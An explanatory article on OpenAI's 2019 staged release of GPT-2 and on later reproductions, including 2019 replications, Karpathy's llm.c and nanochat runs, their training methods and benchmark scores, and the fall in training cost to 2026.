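# Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 and what it says about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model in 2019

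## What did OpenAI withhold in 2019, and why?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a given piece of text. OpenAI, a San Francisco research organization that was then a nonprofit, announced it on 14 February 2019 in four sizes. It published the smallest that day and held back the largest until November, saying that people might use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and other contributors to his open-source project llm.c trained models of the same design from scratch, spending about $20 on the smallest and $672 on the largest. The low cost raises the question of whether withholding the model ever made sense. The answer depends partly on what exactly OpenAI kept back and what it expected a delay to achieve.

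### How GPT-2 works

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is usually a word or part of a word. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on the model, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe starting with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, and merging sequences that often occur together until they had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words get their own tokens, while rare words are split into several.

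The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

GPT-2 computes the factors on the right. It takes up to 1,024 tokens as input and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

It gets from one to the other by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, also known as weights. The smallest model has 124,439,808 of them, according to the online *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. About 38.6 million form a table with 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Most of the others are in twelve processing layers. In those layers, 28.3 million parameters are used for "attention", the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, and 56.7 million are in networks that process each position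 separately.

Training is the search for good values of these weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are random too. The training program shows the model a stretch of real text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. Repeating this over billions of tokens is what makes training expensive. Running a trained model is much cheaper. The weights stay fixed while the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without training it, and a developer who has published the weights cannot take the copies back.

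OpenAI took the text from web pages linked on the social media site Reddit. To find pages that people had thought worth reading, it kept only those whose links had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. Radford and colleagues removed duplicates, and also all of Wikipedia, because many tests of language models draw on it. The resulting collection, which they named WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

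OpenAI trained four models on WebText. They share one design but differ in the number of layers and in how many numbers represent each token. The paper gave the wrong parameter counts, as OpenAI later noted alongside its published code, so older texts call the smallest model "117M". The table also gives each model's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to do so.

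| Model | Parameters as first reported | Layers | Numbers per token | LAMBADA accuracy | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 117M | 12 | 768 | 46.0% | 14 February 2019 |
| GPT-2 (355M) | 345M | 24 | 1,024 | 55.5% | May 2019 |
| GPT-2 (774M) | 762M | 36 | 1,280 | 60.1% | August 2019 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 1,542M (in fact 1,558M) | 48 | 1,600 | 63.2% | November 2019 |

The two largest models beat the previous best result on LAMBADA, 59.2%, while the model OpenAI published first scored well below it.

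### What OpenAI published, and its reasons for keeping the rest

On 14 February OpenAI released the paper, the weights of GPT-2 (124M) and the code for running the model. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code.

The design was therefore public. A reader of the paper knew how many layers GPT-2 (1.5B) had, how wide they were, how it split text into tokens and roughly how to collect the data. To get a working copy, that reader still had to assemble a similar dataset, write a training program and pay for the computation.

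OpenAI gave its reasons in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced the model. It was worried about people using large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. It said there might be others it could not foresee. The post also listed benefits, including writing assistants and better speech recognition.

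The evidence behind the worry was thin, and OpenAI did not hide this. Its staff had picked the sample texts by hand. The model produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical ones. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The closest OpenAI came to demonstrating misuse was a version trained further on Amazon reviews, which could write reviews for a chosen star rating and type of product. The concern was a forecast, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet had the chance to abuse the larger models.

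Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the reasoning to a committee of the US House of Representatives that June. In tests before the release, staff had found that the model tended to continue a prompt in the same style, such as that of a news story or fiction. This range alarmed them, but they did not know how to gather evidence about the threat systematically, or how to weigh it against the model's usefulness to science. Clark (2019) wrote in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that OpenAI was "somewhat uncertain as to the threat" and chose to be cautious, partly to start a conversation among researchers about what they should publish.

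That last motive was already in the February post. OpenAI described the decision as "an experiment" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing risky work, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security already did, and it wanted a test case. A test case can be useful even if the model turns out to be harmless, so GPT-2's later record bears much more directly on OpenAI's fear of misuse than on its wish to set a precedent.

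Neither motive had much to do with fears of a superhuman machine. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the announcement and later left OpenAI, responded when the company revisited the episode in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he rejected the idea that the caution had rested on outdated assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and said "none of it" was premised on such intelligence arriving in a sudden jump. The 2019 announcement supports his account, since every danger it listed was an ordinary kind of online abuse.

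### "Too dangerous to release"

Most people who remember the episode remember it by the phrase "too dangerous to release". The phrase appeared in headlines, but not in OpenAI's announcement or in any of the posts with which it released the larger models. Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, appeared in the *Independent* the day after the announcement. Its headline and opening sentence both attribute the judgment to OpenAI, but none of the OpenAI statements it quotes contains the phrase.

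"Too dangerous" overstated OpenAI's position. According to a Next Web article that criticized both OpenAI and the press, OpenAI explained that it was not completely sure the model was safe, but had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. Its concern was more with text generators in general. Still, OpenAI contributed to the confusion. It had briefed selected journalists in advance, in an email that mixed news of a particular model with the ethics of releasing models at all, and its post said "we are not releasing the trained model", citing malicious applications. A hurried reader could easily take that to mean the model was "too dangerous". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recalled at the end of the year that many machine-learning researchers had suspected a bid for publicity, while people in AI policy had mostly welcomed the decision.

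### What the delay was supposed to do

In the release strategy section of its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it knew some researchers "have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It said that withholding the model would still mean fewer organizations could do so at first, and that AI researchers could use the extra time to discuss the consequences of such systems.

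If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2 (1.5B) in February, anyone able to download a file could have run the model the same day. Without the weights, only people with the skill to rebuild it and the money to train it could have it soon. OpenAI expected that group to be small at first, and presumably to grow, but did not say how fast. Withholding the weights would gain time, but OpenAI did not know how much. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, says that before the announcement OpenAI was unsure whether and how quickly other labs would develop and publish similar systems.

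OpenAI's February 2019 post mentioned only discussion as a purpose of the delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, lists testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society get used to such models.

Any argument from cost has to rest on this passage. OpenAI's claim was about who could reproduce the model in 2019. Testing it requires the price of a training run that year and a rough idea of how many people could afford one and knew how to do it. A price from 2024 shows that reproducing the model had become cheaper by then, which OpenAI would not have disputed.

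### From February to November

The February post contained no timetable for release. OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months and did not say that it would ever publish the larger models. The term "staged release", for publishing a family of models gradually from small to large, first appeared in an update to the post in May, and MIT Technology Review described OpenAI as having "revised its stance". In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that instead of releasing the full model in February, they "adopted a 'staged release' process", which makes the process sound planned from the start. Later writers have tended to repeat this account. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release as taking place over a predetermined amount of time and gives GPT-2 as the example, although OpenAI had announced no such period. OpenAI seems instead to have made a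 series of separate decisions over the nine months, and its reasons changed during that time.

In May OpenAI released GPT-2 (355M). To help others work on detection, it also released part of WebText, a large set of texts generated by all four models, and a simple program for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the largest. It also argued that training a system of similar ability was "well within the reach of many actors already". In February, ease of reproduction had been a limit on what withholding could achieve, and OpenAI now treated it as a reason to release a model.

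OpenAI meanwhile shared the two largest models privately. Four universities and institutes agreed to study them: Cornell examined whether people believe text the models generate, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies how extremists could use them, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin detection. Partners could not share the models or use them commercially, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it. Solaiman and colleagues note that each extra partner also raised the chance of a leak. Any staged release carries this risk. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering access to a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

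OpenAI released the 774M-parameter version of GPT-2 in August 2019. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but no one had publicly released a model with the full 1,558 million parameters. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination among labs was "difficult, but possible". It planned to publish the largest model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model gave it reason not to.

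OpenAI released GPT-2 (1.5B) on 5 November 2019, together with a better detection program. It did so partly because the last increase in size seemed to add little. In Cornell's surveys, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.07 for the 355M one. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its stages so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

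By this point OpenAI had also stopped treating secrecy as much of a safeguard. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was "not a valid release strategy going forward", because the design had been described and the smaller model was out, so motivated people could replicate the results whether or not OpenAI released anything more.

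## How did Karpathy reproduce GPT-2, and how close is the result to the original?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI work, retrained GPT-2 (1.5B) mainly to teach people how such models work. By 2024, OpenAI's weights had been online for more than four years, so nobody had to retrain the model to get a copy. According to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, he was preparing an educational video when he got stuck on problems with PyTorch, the usual Python library for training neural networks, and wrote his own program instead. He called it llm.c, after the language C, though it also uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. In an early description of *llm.c*, Karpathy said he started with GPT-2 because it was "the grand-daddy of LLMs", or large language models.

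### From April to July 2024

Karpathy's program was just over 1,000 lines long on 9 April, when Willison (2024) linked to it in *llm.c*. At first it could only continue training from weights that OpenAI had published. In early May, Karpathy still listed random starting weights, a learning-rate schedule and a modern dataset as missing.

By 28 May llm.c had about 4,000 lines and could train GPT-2 (124M) from scratch. Willison (2024) reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the training run used a server with eight Nvidia A100 processors and 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text.

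Karpathy's four-hour video *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* followed in June and covers a separate run with separate code. He writes a PyTorch program, build-nanogpt, more or less line by line, and trains the model on FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's subset of educational pages. He uses llm.c only in the last few minutes, to compare its speed. He says at the start that an hour and about $10 should be enough, though the run he shows took roughly two hours.

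In July 2024 Karpathy used llm.c to train a model with the same design as GPT-2 (1.5B). The training took 24 hours on a rented server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 processors and cost $672, at $28 an hour. He put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where llmc's collection *1558M GPT-2 llm.c* (2024) dates them to 11 July.

Developers in several countries helped Karpathy build llm.c. He singled out two of them, known on GitHub as ngc92 and ademeure, for the amount of code and expertise they contributed. The cloud company Lambda lent the project processors.

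### One training run, step by step

The PyTorch program and llm.c do the same calculations, so the video is a good guide to both. The numbers below are for GPT-2 (124M).

A script downloads the training text and replaces every token with its number in GPT-2's vocabulary. It puts a special token at the start of each document so that the model can learn where one ends and the next begins. In the video, this produced 100 files of 100 million tokens each. Karpathy kept one file out of training so that he could test the model on new text.

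**Predicting and scoring.** The program cuts the stream of tokens into rows of 1,024, the longest input GPT-2 accepts. The model predicts the next token at every position in a row, so each row gives 1,024 predictions. This calculation is the "forward pass". The program then computes the loss, a single number for how bad the predictions were:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of predictions, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over 50,257 tokens, so its loss should be near ln 50,257, or 10.82. Karpathy got about 11 and took this as a sign that the code was working.

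**Finding the gradient.** The program next works backwards through the same calculation to find, for each of the 124 million weights, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient. Unusual text can produce a very large gradient and disrupt the training, so the program treats the gradient as an arrow and shortens it to length 1 whenever it is longer.

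**Updating the weights.** The simplest method would be to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Karpathy used AdamW, a common refinement that keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the weight's current gradient, w the weight and η the learning rate, then, leaving aside a correction for the first few steps:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − η × [m / (√v + 10⁻⁸) + 0.1w]

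The average m smooths out noise between steps. Dividing it by √v puts the updates to all weights on a similar scale. If a weight's gradient stays steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η whatever the gradient's size. The last term, 0.1w, pulls weights gently towards zero so that none grows too large. Karpathy left it out for some minor parameters.

**Changing the learning rate.** Early gradients are erratic, so the learning rate starts near zero. In the video it climbs in a straight line to 0.0006 over the first 715 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that:

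η(t) = 0.00006 + ½ × (0.0006 − 0.00006) × [1 + cos(π × (t − 715)/(T − 715))]

where t is the current step and T the last one. Large steps early on cover ground quickly, and small ones at the end let the weights settle.

The program updates the weights once for every 524,288 tokens, which is 2¹⁹, or 512 rows of 1,024. Karpathy wanted the half-million-token batch that OpenAI had used for its smallest GPT-3 model, and he picked a power of two because it divides evenly. Each of the eight processors holds a full copy of the model and takes 64 of the 512 rows. When all eight have computed a gradient, they average the results and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. A processor with too little memory for 64 rows can take them in smaller groups and add up the gradients before updating, which gives the same result but takes longer.

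At this batch size, one pass through 10 billion tokens takes 19,073 updates.

### Why the C code is fast

Graphics processors do thousands of multiplications at once, but they often sit idle while data moves to and from memory. PyTorch has to support almost any neural network, and in its plain form it sends the processor many small operations, each reading its inputs from memory and writing its results back. A program written for a single model, such as llm.c, can combine several operations into one and plan its use of memory in advance. It also has less to load, and in the video's side-by-side test llm.c was already training while PyTorch was still preparing its code.

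Most of the speed comes from optimizations that Karpathy also made in PyTorch, rather than from using C. Earlier in the video, he cut the time for a small batch in PyTorch from about 1,000 milliseconds to 90. Less precise arithmetic brought it to about 300, automatic merging of operations to 130, and a faster way of computing attention to 96. In the final comparison, on one processor each, llm.c handled about 223,000 tokens a second and PyTorch about 185,000, making llm.c about 20% faster. Karpathy was not sure he had made the PyTorch version as fast as it could be. The two programs printed identical losses at each step, which is good evidence that llm.c does the calculations correctly.

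### How much computation the $672 run took

The GitHub user bigsnarfdude (2024) posted the command for the 1.5B run and the first ten steps of its log in *1.8B GTP2 script*. The run had 32,000 steps of 1,048,576 tokens each, or 33.6 billion tokens in total, and the model had 1,557,686,400 parameters.

A standard rule puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token. The forward pass needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass about twice as many. So:

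6 × 1.558 × 10⁹ × 3.36 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations

The step times in the log are consistent with the advertised time. Each step after the first took about 2.75 seconds, so 32,000 steps would take 24.4 hours. At that speed, each processor performed around 445 trillion operations a second. The program estimated that it was using 47% of the hardware's theoretical capacity.

| | GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c | GPT-2 (1.5B) in llm.c |
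|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | July 2024 |
| Processors | 8 A100 | 8 H100 |
| Data | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
| Tokens per update | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| Total tokens | 10 billion | 33.6 billion |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Time | 90 minutes | 24 hours |
| Price | about $20 | $672 |

The larger model required more careful use of memory. AdamW's two averages take up as much room as two more copies of the model, so llm.c stored only an eighth of them on each processor. Each processor also worked through its share of a batch in eight groups of 16 rows.

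### How close are the new models to OpenAI's?

Before training anything in the video, Karpathy loaded OpenAI's weights for GPT-2 (124M) into his own code and got coherent text out, which showed that the design was the same. As he put it, some setting of the weights in his program was exactly OpenAI's model, and he had to find, through training, another one that was as good. His weights ended up different from OpenAI's because he started from new random values and trained on different text.

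He judged whether his model was "as good" in two ways. The first was its loss on held-out text. His llm.c run of GPT-2 (124M) became a standard starting point for programmers competing to train the model faster, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the run's loss as 3.28. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 27, compared with 1 in 50,257 before training. In the video, Karpathy measured his model and OpenAI's on FineWeb-Edu, the kind of text his had trained on and OpenAI's had not. His model reached a lower loss, but he said the comparison was not fair.

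His other measure was HellaSwag, a 2019 test in which the task is to pick the right ending for a short description from four options. In one question, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one of the wrong ones, she gets into a bathtub with the dog. Language models wrote the wrong endings, which were chosen because they fooled models but not people. People score about 95%, and guessing gives 25%.

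Models as small as GPT-2 cannot reliably answer with a letter such as "A" or "C", so the program attaches each ending to the description and computes the average loss over the ending's tokens. It counts the ending with the lowest loss as the model's answer. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper did not include HellaSwag, so Karpathy ran it on OpenAI's published weights.

| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag score |
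|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M) | about 100 billion, by Karpathy's account | 29.55% |
| Karpathy's 124M model from the video, overnight run | 40 billion | 33.24% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 (1.5B) | not published | about 49% |
| llm.c 1.5B model, 100,000 steps | 105 billion | 57.7% |
| llm.c 1.5B model, 330,000 steps | 346 billion | 62.7% |

The video's first run, with 10 billion tokens, had already passed OpenAI's small GPT-2 model. The overnight run went through the same data four times and came close to the smallest GPT-3 model, which OpenAI had trained on 300 billion tokens. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so chance would shift a score by about half a point. The overnight run's lead of nearly four points over the small GPT-2 model is too large to be due to chance.

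The two 1.5B scores in the table come from longer runs than the $672 one. Karpathy's *gpt2 1558M final3 hf* describes the first as the same recipe with 100,000 steps instead of 32,000. At the same hourly rate, that run would have cost about $2,100, and the longest run about $6,900. The scores show that the recipe can beat GPT-2 (1.5B) by a wide margin, but they overstate how good the $672 model is. According to Karpathy's *gpt2 1558M final4 hf*, the longest run became unstable around step 330,000. He was about to lose his computing quota, so he went back to a copy saved at step 300,000 and lowered the learning rate steadily from there.

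Karpathy acknowledged that one test is a narrow basis for calling two models equal. In the video he called HellaSwag "not a perfect eval" and suggested a wider set of tests covering mathematics, code and other languages. According to the summary in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), he also cautioned in his write-up of the $672 run that the evaluations were not comprehensive and that llm.c was not yet perfectly tuned or stable. For his later project, nanochat, he used a combined score from 22 tests (Willison, 2026).

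Other people's copies of the small model suggest that the comparison with OpenAI's depends heavily on the test. The model card for *gpt2 small fineweb edu 10b* describes a 124M model with nearly the same settings as Karpathy's. The copy beat OpenAI's model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 43.5% to 39.6%. It lost on LAMBADA, the last-word test that OpenAI used in 2019, by 18.8% to 30.9%, and even on HellaSwag, by 29.0% to 31.2%. OpenAI's paper reported 46.0% on LAMBADA for its model, but it used a different procedure, so that score is not comparable with these.

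The card attributes this pattern to the training data. LAMBADA uses passages from stories, and educational web pages contain few of those. In *gpt2 124m ckpt*, zzkai098 gives a similar explanation for why another 124M model predicts Wikipedia text less well than OpenAI's, and says that the difference is "not a capability gap". That seems too generous, because a model that is much worse at continuing stories is less capable in that respect, whatever the cause. Thomas (2025) trained a model at home on a single consumer graphics card in just over 48 hours and, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, made the more modest claim that it was "almost as good as the original".

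None of these tests measures how convincing readers would find the model's text, which was what worried OpenAI in 2019. Cornell's surveys had tried to measure this for OpenAI's own models, while Karpathy's evidence was a handful of samples. The new 1.5B model is probably about as fluent as the old one, but this is a guess based on its having the same design and training on plenty of clean text.

### What Karpathy had that OpenAI did not

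The biggest difference was the data. In place of WebText, which was never published, Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face built this dataset from Common Crawl, a huge and messy public copy of the web, using Llama 3 to identify educational pages. This kind of filtering wasn't possible in 2019 because it relied on a much newer language model.

Karpathy's small model may have needed less training data than GPT-2 because the data was better. Thomas estimates WebText at roughly 10 billion tokens, so if Karpathy is right that OpenAI trained on 100 billion, GPT-2 went through its data about ten times. Karpathy's model passed GPT-2's HellaSwag score after a single pass through 10 billion tokens. He offered several possible reasons. Careful filtering might have made each token more useful. GPT-2 might have used some of its capacity for other languages, mathematics and code, although other languages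 are a less likely explanation because OpenAI had removed non-English pages from WebText. Or some HellaSwag questions might have been in Karpathy's training data, FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face used HellaSwag to evaluate that dataset while building it. Karpathy hoped Hugging Face had therefore removed any copies of the questions, but using the benchmark this way could also have favoured filters that happen to raise HellaSwag scores.

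The training settings were newer too. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper left out many of them, so Karpathy took the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and AdamW's settings from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. This works because the two models have similar designs. OpenAI used lower learning rates for larger GPT-3 models, but Karpathy's $672 run kept the small model's peak of 0.0006. He had said in the video that OpenAI set GPT-3's learning rates very cautiously and that other people had nearly tripled the small model's rate without trouble.

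Karpathy could also check his work against OpenAI's original models. Anyone rebuilding GPT-2 (1.5B) in the summer of 2019 could load OpenAI's smaller models to test their code, but for the largest they had only the scores and samples OpenAI had published.

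## What has it cost to train GPT-2, from 2019 to 2026?

OpenAI has published no bill for training GPT-2 (1.5B). The figure most people quote, about $43,000, is an outside estimate. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, gets it by multiplying 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors by 168 hours and $8 an hour:

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

Karpathy cites a 2019 Reddit thread and the model card, a page that describes the published model. These are effectively one source, because the card, Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl*, takes both the hardware and the training hours from a Reddit comment by one of GPT-2's authors. The cost calculation also dates from 2019. In sharemywin's *Ask HN*, a thread from that year on the forum Hacker News, a commenter quotes a tweet that said OpenAI used 256 TPUs, and then a Reddit user's correction to 32 TPUs, or $43,000 for a week at list price.

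The model card lists "32 TPUv3 chips". If that were literally true, the estimate would be four times too high, because Google rented out the TPU v3 in devices of four chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives $8 an hour as the price of a whole device, so 32 single chips would have cost about $10,750 for the week.

The 32 probably refers to devices, though. According to Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model*, each device had eight cores, so 32 devices had 256, which would explain the number in the tweet. If so, $43,000 is a fair estimate of what an ordinary customer would have paid for the final training run. OpenAI may have paid less.

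### Two copies made in 2019

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to rebuild the largest GPT-2 model in the spring of 2019. He had never used TPUs or worked with this kind of model. He estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he spent 200 hours on the project and €600–800 of his own money on collecting data and testing code.

The expensive part was computing time, which Google gave him for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud program for researchers. Whenever he needed more, he told the staff, who usually gave it to him without a formal application. The main run used a 512-core machine for about a week, which would have cost around $86,000 at $8 an hour per device.

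The resulting model was poor. Leahy first thought he had matched OpenAI, but he had let test data mix with his training data and made other measurement mistakes. OpenAI helped him redo the tests, and he published the scores in his *Addendum*. The scores are perplexities (e raised to the power of the loss). A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to guessing among 100 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

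| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 (1.5B) | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as GPT-2 (124M), which anyone could already download. He blamed its weakness on his training setup. OpenAI had not published its learning-rate schedule, so he had to guess it. He believed OpenAI had used the Adam optimizer, but Adam needed more memory than he had, so he used a different one. He thought the faults would be easy to fix but did not fix them, and he decided not to release the model.

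Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who also had no experience with language models, did better that August. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, describes starting from the code for Grover, another large text generator published earlier that year. They changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and kept most of its settings.

They tried to rebuild WebText, GPT-2's training data, from OpenAI's description. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Google lent them the machines too, so this was the value of the computing time, not what they spent.

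Gokaslan and colleagues reported that their model's perplexities, which they measured themselves, were similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. OpenAI had not answered their questions about how it ran its tests. They published the weights after OpenAI released the 774M model and before it released GPT-2 (1.5B). For the last part of the nine months, anyone could download a full-size model that seems to have been about as good as OpenAI's.

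Two cases are not many, but they suggest that money was less of an obstacle in 2019 than the $43,000 figure implies, at least for people Google was willing to help. Know-how mattered more, since Leahy failed with more computing power than OpenAI had, while the Brown students succeeded with code and settings that other researchers had already gotten to work. Rebuilding GPT-2 became easier within a few months because of what people published, even though computing was no cheaper.

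### nanochat and the CORE score

After the $672 run of July 2024, the next big drop in price came from nanochat, a complete program for training a small chatbot that Karpathy released in October 2025. Willison reported that nanochat at first took about 12 hours on a server with eight H100 processors to train a model slightly better than GPT-2. At $24 an hour, that comes to $288. On 29 January 2026, Karpathy cut the time to 3.04 hours, or $73.

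"Better than GPT-2" here means a higher CORE score. CORE combines 22 tests of language models, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Each test's result is rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1, and the score is the average:

CORE = average of (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

OpenAI's GPT-2 (1.5B) scores 0.2565, about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfection. Karpathy's January model scored 0.2585.

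That margin is so small that the January result is best read as a tie with GPT-2. When Karpathy trained a later version seven times with identical settings, the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell below GPT-2's, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. The version of 9 March is clearly ahead, with an average of 0.2690 over five runs.

| Date (2026) | Main change | Hours | Price at $24 an hour |
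|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First record | 3.04 | $73 |
| 2 February | Less precise, faster arithmetic | 2.91 | $70 |
| 5 February | Twice as many tokens per update | 2.76 | $66 |
| 3 March | New dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix | 2.02 | $48 |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI program experimenting on a smaller model | 1.80 | $43 |

The times exclude testing. Apidog, a software company, reported a further record of 1.65 hours in March, which works out to about $40. That record still stood in June, according to the AI-generated *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026). By these figures, the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen roughly a thousandfold since 2019.

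### How fast the price fell

| Period | Price | Factor | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to July 2024 | $43,000 to $672 | 64 | 2.2× |
| July 2024 to January 2026 | $672 to $73 | 9 | 4.4× |
| February 2019 to January 2026 | $43,000 to $73 | about 590 | 2.5× |

The cost appears to fall faster after 2024 partly because the target changed. In 2024 Karpathy trained a model with GPT-2's own design for a fixed number of steps. Gundlach notes that it had matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag before the end, so some of the $672 paid for extra training. In 2026 Karpathy was free to change the design, and he stopped as soon as the model reached GPT-2's CORE score. The $73 figure is therefore the price of matching GPT-2's ability, while rebuilding GPT-2 itself would cost closer to $672.

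The averages also don't describe any particular year. A fall of 2.5× a year would have halved the price between February and November 2019, but the Brown students' August estimate was higher than the estimate for OpenAI's own run.

### Why it fell

Karpathy credits better processors, software, algorithms and data. Their effects can be separated roughly, because the price of a run depends on three things:

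price = operations needed ÷ (peak operations per dollar × share of the peak achieved)

Gundlach used this approach for the fall in cost from 2019 to 2024. He estimated that processing power had become about 10 times cheaper and that Karpathy's run needed a third as many operations. He attributed the remaining factor of about 2.5 to software that kept the processors busier.

His figure for processors looks too high. He rated the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second, which is Nvidia's figure for calculations that skip half the numbers in a matrix because they are zero. Judging by the log of the $672 run, the peak for ordinary training is about 950 trillion. With that number, processing power became about 5 times cheaper, and software accounts for a factor of 4. The same calculation for 2024 to 2026, using the operation counts in the two projects' logs, gives a very different result.

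| Cause | 2019 to 2024 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper processing power | about 5× | 1.2× |
| Fewer operations | about 3× | about 7× |
| Processors kept busier | about 4× | 1.1× |

The second and third factors for the earlier period are uncertain because they depend on Karpathy's belief that OpenAI trained on 100 billion tokens. If OpenAI used 200 billion, the number of operations fell by 6× and software contributed only 2×, but the product of the two is still about 12.

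Better data partly explains why training GPT-2 took fewer operations by 2024. Gundlach thinks that how developers use data mattered at least as much, since OpenAI trained on the same text repeatedly and Karpathy had enough text to avoid doing so.

From 2024 to 2026 the processors stayed the same, so nearly all the saving came from needing fewer operations. Most of the ideas came from the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition to match Karpathy's GPT-2 (124M) run in less time. One is an optimizer called Muon, which treats all the updates to a layer as one matrix and evens out their strength in different directions, whereas AdamW scales the update to each weight separately. Another is a set of tables that store extra numbers for each token. These add about 150 million parameters but almost no computation, because the program only looks the numbers up. In nanochat, three of every four layers also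 look back over only the last 1,024 tokens instead of all 2,048.

The speedrun is useful for measuring such gains because its rules fix the processors, the data and the target. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a factor of 31. Ideas taken directly from existing research or software accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6. Some of the tricks work only for the small model, and Karpathy found that several did not help nanochat.

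Over the full seven years, the number of operations needed to train GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 20, or 1.5× a year. This is close to the 1.6× to 1.7× a year that METR cites from two separate analyses, although their estimates of the total gain differ widely.

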